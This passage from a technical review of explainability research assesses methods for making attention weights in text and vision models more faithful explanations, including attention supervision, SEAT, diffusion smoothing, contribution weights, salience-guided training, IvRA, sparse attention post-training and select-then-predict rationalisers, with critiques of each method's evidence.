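BERT improved substantially on new topics. Its F1 score rose from 0.69 to about 0.79, close to the 0.82 it reached on familiar topics. But none of the other three models improved on new topics. The largest ratio, 1.22, also came from a model that started with a low score. ModernBERT rose from 0.50 to 0.61 on HateXplain, where ordinary BERT scored 0.66.

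Kamp and colleagues found a higher average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task, and the increase was consistent in 10 of those, judging by the confidence intervals. In six others, the whole interval lies below 1. Each interval is based on three runs, so individual cases are uncertain. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) also found that attention supervision had a modest effect on performance, which varied with the architecture.

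#### Does sufficiency predict which rationales help?

Kamp and colleagues expected rationales to be most useful when the marked words alone were enough for a prediction. They measured this with sufficiency, where lower is better, and calculated it for the correct label instead of the predicted one.

Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency did not predict which rationales helped when used for supervision. For BERT, the correlation between sufficiency and the gain from supervision was −0.49, but six datasets were too few for this to be significant. For the other models, the correlation was weak or absent. Sufficiency was also unrelated to how well a model could learn to identify the marked words. For individual texts, high sufficiency scores tended to accompany correct predictions, the opposite of what they had expected. They conclude that sufficiency reflects the influence of the surrounding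 context more than the value of the rationale, and propose calling it "contextual impact".

Part of the pattern in individual texts follows from the definition of sufficiency. In a task with two classes, sufficiency can exceed 0.5 only if the full text gives the correct label a probability above 0.5, which makes the prediction correct. A value below −0.5 guarantees an error for the same reason. Kamp and colleagues observed these same thresholds for BERT on new topics, so we learn little about context from them. The lack of a link with learning doesn't depend on this arithmetic.

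### Changed reliance or only regularisation?

A model might do better on new data because it has stopped using shortcuts. The improvement might also come from regularisation, where the added loss keeps the model from fitting accidental patterns in its training data, whether or not the model uses the marked words.

Stacey and colleagues tested whether the content of the rationales mattered by shuffling the target weights within each sentence. With shuffled targets, accuracy on SNLI was 89.50 percent, lower than without supervision, and accuracy on MultiNLI also fell. So restraining the weights is not enough, and the target has to favour suitable words. But a shuffled target often favours the wrong words. A fairer control might favour all nouns and verbs, because supervision had also moved attention from punctuation and words like "the" to nouns and verbs in general.

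They also found that, in the layer below the supervised one, the share of attention on the premise (including the marker that follows it) rose from 31 to 55 percent. The gain in accuracy was twice as large on SNLI's hard examples, which a model that sees only the hypothesis gets wrong. Both findings suggest that BERT used the premise more, but neither shows that it relied on the words people marked.

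Other results show more clearly that performance can improve without much change in what the model relies on. In the sentiment experiments, supervising top-layer attention raised the average F1 score on all four sets of unfamiliar reviews, while most other measures of word importance stayed the same. Ferreira and colleagues found that the score rose largely because fewer training runs did badly on new data. Across runs, agreement with the rationales did not predict performance on unfamiliar reviews.

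With images, networks that learned from CLIP's poor regions were about as accurate as those that learned from masks, with each kind doing better in about half of the 18 comparisons. Networks can evidently get much of the benefit without a heat map that covers the object. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had already found that training with masks helped when the test images differed from the training images, but that the size of the benefit was not closely related to how far the heat maps had moved to the right features. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) raises the same concern about current methods, which may improve how explanations look without improving how the model decides.

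Kamp and colleagues tested this more directly on text. If supervision had taught a model to rely on the marked words, those words alone should produce nearly the same prediction as the full text, and sufficiency should move towards zero. In BERT and Pythia, sufficiency moved further from zero on average or varied more from task to task.

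## Does attention that resists small perturbations explain more?

Several methods train or modify a model so that small perturbations barely change its attention weights or its predictions. They made text and image classifiers more stable, usually with little loss of accuracy, but there is much less evidence that the weights became better explanations. Stability is reasonable to want in a heat map, but even a perfectly stable map can be unrelated to the prediction.

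### Stable maps and weights that matter

Suppose someone replaces "superb" with "excellent" in a review and the classifier makes nearly the same prediction. If the heat map now shades a completely different word, it is hard to believe both maps. An explanation should therefore change only slightly when the text or a word's embedding changes slightly.

Attention weights can resist small perturbations and still pass the permutation test, which checks whether predictions change when the weights are shuffled, because the two involve different changes. For example, if the text "superb cast" has per-word logits of 3 and 0 and attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of the positive class is 0.937. Replacing "superb" with "excellent" might shift the weights to 0.88 and 0.12 and lower the probability to 0.933, while swapping the original weights lowers it to 0.57.

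Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness. If a new word makes a brittle model rely on other parts of the text, a faithful map has to change too. A constant map, such as one that always shades the first word, never changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that such a map is the best possible explanation by any measure of stability alone. They therefore also measure infidelity, the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts for a large perturbation and the change that occurs. Averaging an explanation over nearby inputs usually improved both measures, so some smoothing can help as long as a separate test checks that the map is still faithful to the model.

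### Adversarial training of attention

An early way to make attention more robust came from Kitada and Iyatomi (2020), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*. At each training step, they find the change to the attention scores that would raise the loss most, and train the model to predict correctly despite it. With $s$ for the scores before the softmax, the perturbation and the new loss are

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \quad g = \nabla_s L(s) \qquad\qquad L_{\text{total}} = L(s) + \lambda L(s + r)$$

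where $\epsilon$ sets the size of the perturbation and $\lambda$ is 1. A variant builds the perturbation from the differences between words' scores, to sharpen the contrast where attention is nearly even.

In bidirectional LSTMs, the variant raised F1 from 79.3 to 82.2 on SST and from 88.8 to 90.2 on IMDb. The correlation between attention and gradients rose on all ten tasks, for example from 0.65 to 0.88 on SST. Random noise, used as a control, raised F1 on SST almost as much, to 81.9, but lowered the correlation on eight of the ten tasks, including to 0.53 on SST. Getting a model used to disturbed attention evidently isn't enough to bring its attention closer to the gradients.

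*Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Kitada and Iyatomi, 2021) extended the method to unlabelled text by looking for the perturbation that most changes the model's own prediction. The model reached an F1 of 83.2 on SST, and its attention on film reviews agreed better with human rationales, which is a gain in plausibility.

Neither study tested whether the predictions still depended on the weights, and there is some reason to doubt that they did. In the first, Kitada and Iyatomi raised $\epsilon$ as high as 30, and performance hardly changed. If two words have scores of 2 and 0, a perturbation of length 2.8 is enough to swap their weights. The easiest way for a model to withstand such a swap is to put the label into every hidden state, which is the leakage that tying is meant to prevent.

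### SEAT

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, replace the ordinary attention weights $\alpha$ with substitute weights $\tilde\alpha$ that have to meet three requirements. They must give nearly the same prediction as the ordinary weights and share most of their $k$ top-weighted words with them. The prediction must also stay nearly the same when a disturbance $\delta$ of limited size is added to the substitute weights. Training minimises

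$$D(\hat y_{\tilde\alpha}, \hat y_{\alpha}) + \lambda_1 \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le R} D(\hat y_{\tilde\alpha}, \hat y_{\tilde\alpha+\delta}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{top}}$$

$$L_{\text{top}} = \frac{1}{2k}\Big(\sum_{t \in T} |\alpha_t - \tilde\alpha_t| + \sum_{t \in \tilde T} |\alpha_t - \tilde\alpha_t|\Big)$$

Here $D$ is a cross-entropy between two predictions, and $T$ and $\tilde T$ are the top $k$ positions under the ordinary and the substitute weights. The last term compares weights rather than counting shared top words, because that count changes only in jumps and so has no useful gradient. By default $k$ is 7, $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 1,000.

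The middle term perturbs the attention weights but not the text. Hu and colleagues reason that new random seeds, noisy embeddings and replaced words all show up as changes in attention, so a model that tolerates changed weights should tolerate all of these. But their ideal is an infinite $R$ with no change in the prediction. A model that reached it would make the same prediction under any weights, which is the property that made attention a poor explanation in 2019.

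#### What the experiments found

Hu and colleagues tested a simple recurrent network, a bidirectional LSTM and BERT with an added attention layer. They tested stability on SST, the Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and two sets of tweets, one labelled for hate speech and one for emotion. They replaced the emotion tweets with IMDb when testing explanations.

Adding noise to one word's embedding shifted the LSTM's attention on SST by a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.027 with ordinary training and about 0.00000002 with SEAT. Kitada and Iyatomi's variant made the predictions more stable, but its attention moved more than ordinary attention in all 12 combinations of encoder and dataset. SEAT's near-perfect stability did not hold in a separate experiment with a noise setting ten times as high, where the LSTM's divergence was 0.028 with SEAT and 0.059 without it.

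The next table shows ordinary attention and then SEAT. Sensitivity here is the smallest change to the embeddings of the most attended words that flips the label. Lower is better, because a small change to an important word should matter. (Yeh and colleagues use the same term for how far an explanation moves.)

| Encoder and dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
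| Recurrent network, SST | 5.744 → 6.016 | 0.001 → 0.000 | 0.090 → 0.076 | 0.811 → 0.813 |
| LSTM, SST | 5.182 → 5.435 | 0.255 → 0.000 | 0.086 → 0.076 | 0.809 → 0.802 |
| BERT, SST | 0.003 → 0.497 | 0.310 → 0.000 | 0.009 → 0.004 | 0.912 → 0.907 |
| Recurrent network, hate speech | 0.009 → 6.558 | 0.066 → 0.000 | 0.138 → 0.129 | 0.553 → 0.579 |
| LSTM, hate speech | 4.203 → 6.240 | 0.112 → 0.025 | 0.142 → 0.140 | 0.524 → 0.543 |
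| BERT, hate speech | 0.000 → 0.153 | 0.401 → 0.006 | 0.016 → 0.015 | 0.493 → 0.545 |

SEAT scored best or tied for best on all three explanation measures for every encoder and dataset. F1 never fell by more than 0.8 points and often rose, but Hu and colleagues used F1 on the test data to decide when to stop training, which inflates the results a little.

The comprehensiveness figures are puzzling because some exceed 1, the largest possible fall in probability. If they are percentages, removing the highlighted words lowered the predicted probability by less than 7 points, and by less than half a point in BERT. For ordinary BERT attention on HateXplain, Eilertsen and colleagues measured a fall of about 45 points. The words that SEAT highlights may be enough for the prediction, but the model apparently doesn't need them.

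Hu and colleagues also trained models on SST with only some of the terms, which is the closest test of whether stability itself helps. Adding the stability term alone improved sufficiency and sensitivity but lowered comprehensiveness in all three encoders, most of all in the LSTM, where it fell from 5.182 to 2.219. In BERT, most of the improvement in comprehensiveness and sufficiency appeared only when the top-word term was included. This is odd because a perfect copy of the ordinary weights would score no better than the original.

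#### Inherited faults

The top-word requirement usefully rules out a constant map. On SST and Rotten Tomatoes, the overlap with the ordinary top words reached 93 percent. But the requirement assumes that the ordinary weights already pick out the right words. If an ordinary model puts its weight on a full stop, or on "Medicare" when the evidence is "hurt", SEAT is trained to do the same, with weights that change less under small perturbations. The objective also doesn't require a hidden state to represent its own word.

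### Smoothing a vision transformer

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a text transformer processes words. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, call its attention faithful if two conditions hold for every image $x'$ within a distance $R$ of the original $x$:

$$\frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x')|}{k} \ge \beta \qquad\qquad D(\hat y(x), \hat y(x')) \le \gamma$$

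The definition requires the top $k$ patches and the prediction to stay mostly the same. It covers only stability, so a model that always highlighted the same patches and predicted "dog" would satisfy it.

The method, denoised diffusion smoothing, needs no retraining. It adds random Gaussian noise to the image, removes the noise with a pretrained diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to the unchanged transformer. Certifying a result requires repeating these steps many times with fresh noise, averaging the attention maps, and finding which class the transformer predicts most often.

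The guarantee comes from adding noise to the image. If two images are a distance $r$ apart and both receive noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the Rényi divergence between the noisy versions, a measure of how different two distributions are, is at most $a r^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $a$ is the order of the divergence. No later computation can increase it. The predicted class therefore can't change if the divergence is smaller than a change of class would require, and a similar argument applies to the top patches. More noise widens the protected region but damages the image, so the method includes a denoiser.

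The protected region is small. If 99 percent of the noisy copies get one class and the rest get another, Hu and colleagues' formula guarantees the class up to a distance of about $1.9\sigma$, measured over the whole image. Their main experiments used attacks that could shift every colour value by up to 8/255, which was also the value of $\sigma$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 such values, so shifting them all by the full amount moves the image by about $388\sigma$. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover these attacks, and the evidence for robustness to them is experimental. Attacks succeeded on 23 percent of images at 1.5 times the protected radius and on 64 percent at twice the radius.

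#### The 2025 reproduction

*[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Kurek, Trejter and colleagues, 2025) repeated the ImageNet experiments and broadly confirmed the two main empirical claims. Under attack, smoothing made heat maps match the objects in the images better, and it improved results when pixels were removed in order of their value on the map. The second result is better evidence of faithfulness than the first, which concerns plausibility, and on a sample of 4,000 images the methods ranked as they had in the original paper.

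The gains were modest. The share of correctly labelled pixels rose from 73 to 77 percent for a map that combines attention with gradients and relevance scores. For raw attention weights, it rose from 64 to 67 percent in one transformer but fell from 66 to 60 percent in another, so the benefit for attention itself is doubtful.

Kurek and colleagues also noticed that the original scores rise in identical steps from one explanation method to the next across three models and three datasets, with only two exceptions. Measurements are seldom that regular, and the reproduction's scores were not. The original authors told them that the public code was outdated but never sent the newer version. Until someone can run the newer version, the reproduction's figures are safer to use.

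Kurek and colleagues could not verify either of the two theorems they examined, so they restated both as conjectures and offered revised versions. One theorem needs only a small repair, which is to require the change in the prediction to be strictly below the threshold, because two classes can tie at the threshold itself. The other, on how much noise is enough, has a more serious problem. Its proof uses the smallest divergence at which the top patches stay the same, but a guarantee needs the smallest at which they change. Kurek and colleagues replace this step with an earlier result, but their revised theorem mistakenly requires the noise variance to be at most the larger of two thresholds, when their derivation requires it to exceed both. They also could not vouch for the algorithm that computes the protected radius, and would rather call the model "a robust ViT" than a faithful one.

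Smoothing also takes much more computation. With only two noisy copies of each image, it lengthened the object-matching experiment from about one hour to ten on half of an A100 graphics processor. Carbon emissions rose about fivefold for the combined map and sixteenfold for raw attention. Hu and colleagues describe the method as fast, at about 0.32 seconds per copy, but they also suggest repeating it as many as 100,000 times, which would take almost nine hours per image at that speed.

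## Do these changes work inside pretrained transformers?

Researchers have changed the attention of several pretrained transformers and improved their scores on erasure tests, usually losing no more than a few points of accuracy. An attention weight determines less of what a word contributes in a transformer than in an LSTM, so it is harder to tell whether the weights now explain more. The most drastic change removes over 99 percent of the attention links in a language model. This makes the model's computation much easier to trace, but the remaining links don't fully explain a prediction.

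### Many weights and a path around them

In the small text classifiers, a single attention layer stood between the encoder and the classifier, so everything the classifier received had passed through one set of weights. A transformer uses attention to build the hidden states themselves, and each of BERT's 144 heads computes a set of weights for every position. A text of 20 tokens therefore has 144 × 20 × 20 = 57,600 weights. A heat map needs only 20 numbers, one per token, so someone has to decide how to combine the weights.

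A transformer's attention map depends partly on how the researcher chooses to combine weights across heads and layers. A common choice is to take the last layer's weights from BERT's classification token and average them over the heads. Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas (2022), in *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision*, instead try many combinations of heads and layers and keep, for each text, the map that scores as most faithful.

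Transformers also have a residual path. If we leave out normalisation, the attention part of a layer turns the state $x_i$ at position $i$ into

$$x_i' = x_i + o_i \qquad\qquad o_i = \sum_h \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, v_j^{(h)}$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to position $j$, and the value vector $v_j^{(h)}$ is the state $x_j$ multiplied by learned matrices. The term $x_i$ bypasses attention. If the classification token already encodes a review's sentiment by the tenth layer, changing the last layer's attention weights may hardly affect the prediction, even if those weights are concentrated on "superb".

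### A large weight on a short vector

The effect of a weight also depends on the value vector it multiplies. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to the marker at the start of a text and 0.2 to "superb". If their value vectors are (0.5, 0) and (3, 4), the head adds (0.4, 0) for the marker, which has length 0.4, and (0.6, 0.8) for "superb", which has length 1. The marker has four times the weight, but the vector it adds is less than half as long.

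Differences of this size occur in real models. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) reports that, in one head of BERT's second layer, the vectors that attention weights multiply ranged in length from 0.96 to 12.66. A token with the shortest vector would need about 13 times the weight to add as much to the output as a token with the longest.

Direction matters too, because vectors can cancel each other out. *Contribution Weights* measures a token's share of the output as

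$$c_{ij} = \frac{o_i^\top(\alpha_{ij} v_j)}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o_i\rVert}\,\cos(o_i, v_j)$$

The shares sum to 1, but a token has a negative share if its contribution points away from the output. In the example, the output is (1, 0.8), so the marker has a share of 0.24 and "superb" has 0.76. If the marker's value vector were (−0.5, 0), the marker would have a share of −0.12 and "superb" would have 1.12. The heat map would be the same, with the marker shaded four times as darkly as "superb".

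Something similar happens in large language models, where the first token often receives a lot of attention but adds little. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token gets 71 percent of the attention on average but has a share of only 14 percent. (The paper prints identical figures for a 3-billion-parameter model, so one set may be a copying error.) In a 1-billion-parameter model, the figures are 63 and 24 percent.

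### Raw attention compared with value-aware measures

In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Cirone tested four measures of a token's importance: the raw attention weight, the weight times the length of the value vector, that product divided by the length of the layer's output, and the size of the contribution share. They tested them in four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using mathematical word problems and educational web text. At every layer, they set the value vectors of the highest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the text. They then did the same with the lowest-ranked tokens, which should do little damage if the measure is good.

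Raw attention was the least faithful of the four measures. Including the length of the value vectors improved faithfulness, and including their direction improved it most. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution shares for tokens after the first. The weight multiplied by relative length explained 58 percent, and the weight multiplied by the cosine explained 83 percent.

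The comparison left out attention sinks. When the researchers also allowed sinks to be removed, raw attention ranked them at the top and the models collapsed immediately. Raw attention would then have looked better than the contribution shares under the usual rule that greater damage means a better ranking. The collapse also shows that a token can have a small share of a layer's output and still be indispensable. Leaving sinks out is reasonable if the aim is to find words that carry content, but the result then applies only to ordinary tokens. All four measures rank positions within a layer, not words.

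Repairs that alter only the weights control just one of several factors. If a new loss halves the weight on "cast", training can double the length of that word's value vector and leave the weighted sum unchanged. This may partly explain why supervising BigBird-RoBERTa's top-layer attention changed little else. Training can't compensate in this way for a weight of exactly zero, because the product is zero however long the value vector is.

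### Salience-guided training

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, trained transformers to attend to salient words without asking anyone to mark them. They scored the words with TextRank, a method for extracting keywords. It builds a graph of each text, with a node for every word or word piece and an edge between those that occur close together. The score of node $i$ is

$$\sigma_i = (1-d) + d\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{\sigma_j}{|N(j)|}$$

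where $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours and $d$ is a constant. TextRank updates the scores until they settle. A node scores highly if it has many neighbours, especially ones with few other neighbours.

For "a superb film with a superb cast", with $d$ = 0.85 and edges only between adjacent words, the scores, scaled to sum to 1, are 0.29 for "superb", 0.20 each for "a", "film" and "with", and 0.11 for "cast". "Superb" scores highest because it occurs twice, not because it is positive. In a text without repeated words, this graph would give each word a score that depends only on its position, unless one first removed common words, a step Chrysostomou and Aletras don't mention.

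The scores enter the training loss as a target for attention:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t \alpha_t \log\frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the last layer's attention from the classification token to token $t$, averaged over the heads. The loss therefore acts directly only on this average and sets no target for the earlier layers' weights. It is also very weak, because its coefficient $\lambda$ is 0.001 or 0.0001. Even with the larger value, a divergence of 1 adds only as much to the total loss as lowering the correct label's probability from 1 to 0.999.

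Chrysostomou and Aletras used BERT on three datasets and the related models SciBERT and RoBERTa on one each. The table shows the F1 score and, for three of the four token rankings they tested, the fraction of tokens they had to delete before the decision flipped. Each cell gives the result for ordinary training, then for salience-guided training. In Evidence Inference, the model reads reports of clinical trials and judges how a treatment affected an outcome. SemEval consists of tweets labelled for sentiment.

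| Dataset | Attention | Attention × gradient | Integrated gradients | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.57 → 0.48 | 0.63 → 0.61 | 0.91 → 0.91 |
| AG News | 0.43 → 0.53 | 0.52 → 0.50 | 0.63 → 0.57 | 0.93 → 0.93 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.25 → 0.14 | 0.25 → 0.12 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.82 → 0.80 |
| MultiRC | 0.40 → 0.19 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 0.42 → 0.33 | 0.76 → 0.76 |
| SemEval | 0.43 → 0.39 | 0.48 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.58 → 0.57 |

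The F1 score fell by at most 2 points, and the decision flipped after fewer deletions than before in 19 of 20 comparisons. The exception was raw attention on AG News, where flipping the decision took noticeably more deletions.

As with Task-Scaling, rankings that don't use attention improved too, so the models' predictions may have become easier to flip. Chrysostomou and Aletras report results for a random order only in the ordinary models, so we can't tell whether this happened. Easier flipping probably doesn't fully explain attention's improvement, though, because on SST the fraction fell by 0.13 for attention and by only 0.02 for integrated gradients, and on MultiRC by 0.21 and 0.09. On the tweets, however, attention gained no more than the other rankings.

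They also trained new classifiers on only the words each model had attended to most. On SST, F1 was 0.87 with words from the salience-guided model and 0.83 with words from the ordinary one. On the tweets, the scores were 0.53 and 0.48, and on the other datasets they differed little or not at all. When the target gave every word equal salience, F1 was only 0.82 on SST and 0.43 on the tweets, so TextRank's scores helped. However, a new classifier can do well on words that predict the label even if the first model did not rely on them.

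Chrysostomou and Aletras hoped the loss would reduce the mixing of information between positions, but they did not measure mixing, so the main evidence that the weights became more faithful is the erasure results, which are encouraging on three of the five datasets.

### Training on the test's own measure

In *IvRA*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2024) trained transformers directly on faithfulness measures, without a target for the attention weights. They used ELECTRA, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. Their explanation combines attention from all heads and layers, and the model learns how much each head, each layer and each feature of the queries and keys should count.

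The tokens with the highest combined scores form an extract $r$. With $p$ for the probability of the predicted class, the losses for comprehensiveness and sufficiency simplify to

$$L_{\text{comp}} = \max\!\big(0,\; 1 + \log p(x \setminus r) - \log p(x)\big)$$

$$L_{\text{suff}} = \max\!\big(0,\; 0.1 + \log p(x) - \log p(r)\big)$$

If the predicted probability is 0.90 with the full text, the comprehensiveness loss reaches zero once removing the extract lowers that probability to 0.33. The sufficiency loss reaches zero only when using the extract alone raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.995.

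The table compares ordinary last-layer attention with the trained explanations. It shows the softmax-normalised version of these explanations for comprehensiveness and the sparsemax version for sufficiency, since these generally did best.

| Model and dataset | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA, IMDb | 0.115 → 0.323 | 0.130 → 0.040 |
| ELECTRA, SNLI | 0.097 → 0.427 | 0.679 → 0.220 |
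| GPT-2, IMDb | 0.095 → 0.273 | 0.143 → 0.053 |
| GPT-2, SNLI | 0.035 → 0.386 | 0.747 → 0.347 |
| Llama-2, IMDb | 0.131 → 0.325 | 0.111 → 0.016 |
| Llama-2, SNLI | 0.104 → 0.433 | 0.599 → 0.221 |

The two columns come from different models, because Xie and colleagues trained a separate model for each measure. Models trained with several losses combined did worse on each measure than models trained for it alone. Training for sufficiency lowered ELECTRA's accuracy by less than a point, and training for comprehensiveness lowered it by 1.9 to 3.7 points. Training for consistency, which means giving similar explanations when hidden states are similar, lowered it by 6.5 to 10.4 points.

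The improvements are large, but after such training the scores are no longer good evidence of faithfulness. A model's comprehensiveness score can rise because its explanation includes the words the model relies on, or because the model has learned to lose confidence when any words are missing.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed that the same explanations can be made to score much higher. They trained a detector to tell full texts from extracts and from texts with the extract removed. For a full text, their system returned the ordinary model's prediction and explanation. It reported complete confidence in the predicted label for an extract, and none for the remaining text. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of attention from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the F1 score. The comprehensiveness of randomly chosen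 words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored with the ordinary model.

The losses used by Xie and colleagues reward the same behaviour, though they did not build such a detector. Selecting the top tokens is a hard cut-off that gradients can't pass through without a workaround, and they don't describe one. Without one, the losses would train the model's response to shortened texts but give no direct signal about which words to select. Testing the trained models on randomly selected words would have shown how much of the gain came from this change in how they respond to shortened texts.

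Comparing erasure scores across models is risky even when the models weren't trained on the measure. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows with toy models that the highest and lowest possible scores depend on how a model works inside, and proposes rescaling each score to its model's own range. Rescaling would make the comparison with ordinary attention fairer, but it wouldn't correct for what a model has learned about shortened texts. A test that played no part in training, such as one with a planted word, would be a better check. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that existing measures may not fully capture interpretability. Their only test against something outside the training losses measured plausibility.

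### Language models with few attention links

In late 2025, a different approach appeared that makes attention sparse in every layer of a language model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start from a pretrained model and add a gate to each link between two positions in each head. The gate $A_{ij}$ is either open (1) or closed (0), and the head's output becomes

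$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j \qquad\qquad P(A_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-q_i^\top k_j)}$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key vectors that also determine the attention weight. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss below a fixed limit. As long as the loss is under the limit, the pressure to close gates increases. The surviving weights need not sum to 1, so unlike with sparsemax, a head can add nothing at all at a given position and let the residual path carry the state forward.

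Prediction loss rose only slightly. For GPT-2, the loss was 3.48 before training and the limit was 3.50, and 0.22 percent of the links stayed open. For OLMo-7B, the loss was 2.25 before training and the limit was 2.29, and 0.44 percent of the links stayed open. Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits, so perplexity, the exponential of the loss, rose by roughly 2 percent for GPT-2 and 4 percent for OLMo. In a 64-token text, an average GPT-2 head kept fewer than ten links. OLMo largely kept its performance on standard benchmarks. Training on a single H100 graphics processor took 7 days for GPT-2 and 14 for OLMo.

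#### Smaller circuits

Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits, the sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task. They compared a prompt with an altered version that leads to a different answer, and ranked components by how much the answer changed when they replaced one component's activity. They kept only the top components active and counted how many it took to recover 90 percent of the preference for the right answer. To copy a sequence of letters, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads, while the sparse version needed 9. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links.

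A smaller number of links is partly guaranteed, because the sparse models have so few left. It is more informative that removing the rest raised the loss so little. Sparsity also made individual steps easier to follow. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the influence of the features for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in ordinary GPT-2.

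Attention is a transformer's only route between positions, so removing attention links in every layer limits how information from different words mixes. One can then trace the remaining links from the answer back to the input words. Putting sparsemax on top of an LSTM does less, because the encoder has already mixed the words.

However, a word behind a closed gate still affects the weights of the other words, because the model computes the softmax over all positions before it applies the gates. Suppose there are only two positions, one open and one closed, and both have a score of 2. The open one then has a weight of 0.5. If the closed position's score drops to 0, the open one's weight rises to 0.88, although no vector has passed through the closed gate.

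#### What the circuits explain

The circuits explain the sparse model, which doesn't work in quite the same way as the original. The sparse and ordinary GPT-2 shared about 40 to 50 percent of their most important heads. For individual links, the overlap was only 5 to 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly matched heads. Draye and colleagues expected this, since they wanted the model to reorganise its computation. A developer who wants the simpler circuits would therefore have to use the sparse model itself.

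*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need to fine-tune a trained language model as the method's main limitation. Draye and colleagues also trained a small sparse transformer from scratch to add two-digit numbers. Its first layer attended to the digits to be added, and its second to the carried digit when there was one. They leave open whether training a language model this way from the start would give simpler circuits. Another approach, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), makes the model's parameters sparse instead of its attention.

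Draye and colleagues say that sparse circuits "should not be treated as complete explanations of model behaviour". Attention links show where information moves, but much of a transformer's computation happens within each position, in layers that have no gates. The researchers tested whether a few components could reproduce an answer on tasks such as copying letters and completing a sentence with the right name. They did not check whether deleting the words that the open links point to changes the prediction. That check would be needed to show that a heat map of a film review explains the model's prediction.

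## Does selecting words before prediction guarantee a faithful explanation?

Selecting words before prediction guarantees that the deleted words never reach the predicting network. They can still influence the result, because the network that selects the words has read the whole text, and its choice of words can reveal the label. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 indicate that selectors and predictors trained together learn such signals. The loss of accuracy has ranged from zero to about 30 points, depending on the method and the task.

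### A selector and a separate predictor

Even under sparse attention, a word with no weight can affect the prediction through its neighbours' hidden states. A select-then-predict model removes words before the predictor encodes the text. A selector reads the text and gives each word a mask value $z_t$ of 1 (keep) or 0 (delete), and a predictor with its own encoder reads only the words that remain.

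Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained the two networks together, without human rationales, by minimising the expected value of

$$\text{cost}(z) = \lVert \hat y - y\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions, the second penalises long selections, and the third penalises scattered ones. Selecting three adjacent words in the middle of a text adds 2 to the last sum, because the mask switches on and off once, while selecting three isolated words adds 6.

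Because a mask value jumps between 0 and 1, gradients can't pass through it. Lei and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning instead. They sampled several masks for each text and estimated the gradient for the selector's parameters $\phi$ as the average of

$$\text{cost}(z)\,\nabla_\phi \log p(z \mid x)$$

Training then makes costly masks less likely relative to cheap ones.

One test of the method used beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. When the model kept 14 percent of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96 percent of them came from sentences that people had marked as about appearance, compared with 81 percent of the words with the highest attention weights in an ordinary model. This agreement with people's markings is evidence of plausibility. The error in the predicted ratings stayed close to that of a model that used the full review.

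### Masks that gradients can pass through

Sampling makes training unstable, so Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replaced the yes-or-no draw with a continuous one. They draw a number between 0 and 1, stretch the range to −0.1 to 1.1, and set anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. In one setting they illustrate, about 16 percent of draws are exactly 0 and 21 percent are exactly 1. Gradients can flow through the values in between, and training can aim for a chosen proportion of selected words.

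On SST with five classes instead of two, the model scored 45.8 percent while keeping about 40 percent of the text. The full-text model scored 47.4 percent, and a version trained by sampling scored 42.2 percent.

These masks give the predictor more information than a list of the selected words would. Mask values can be fractions even at test time, so a word multiplied by 0.1 counts as selected just like a word multiplied by 1. A deleted word becomes a vector of zeros that keeps its place in the sequence, so the predictor can detect how many words are missing and where.

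### FRESH

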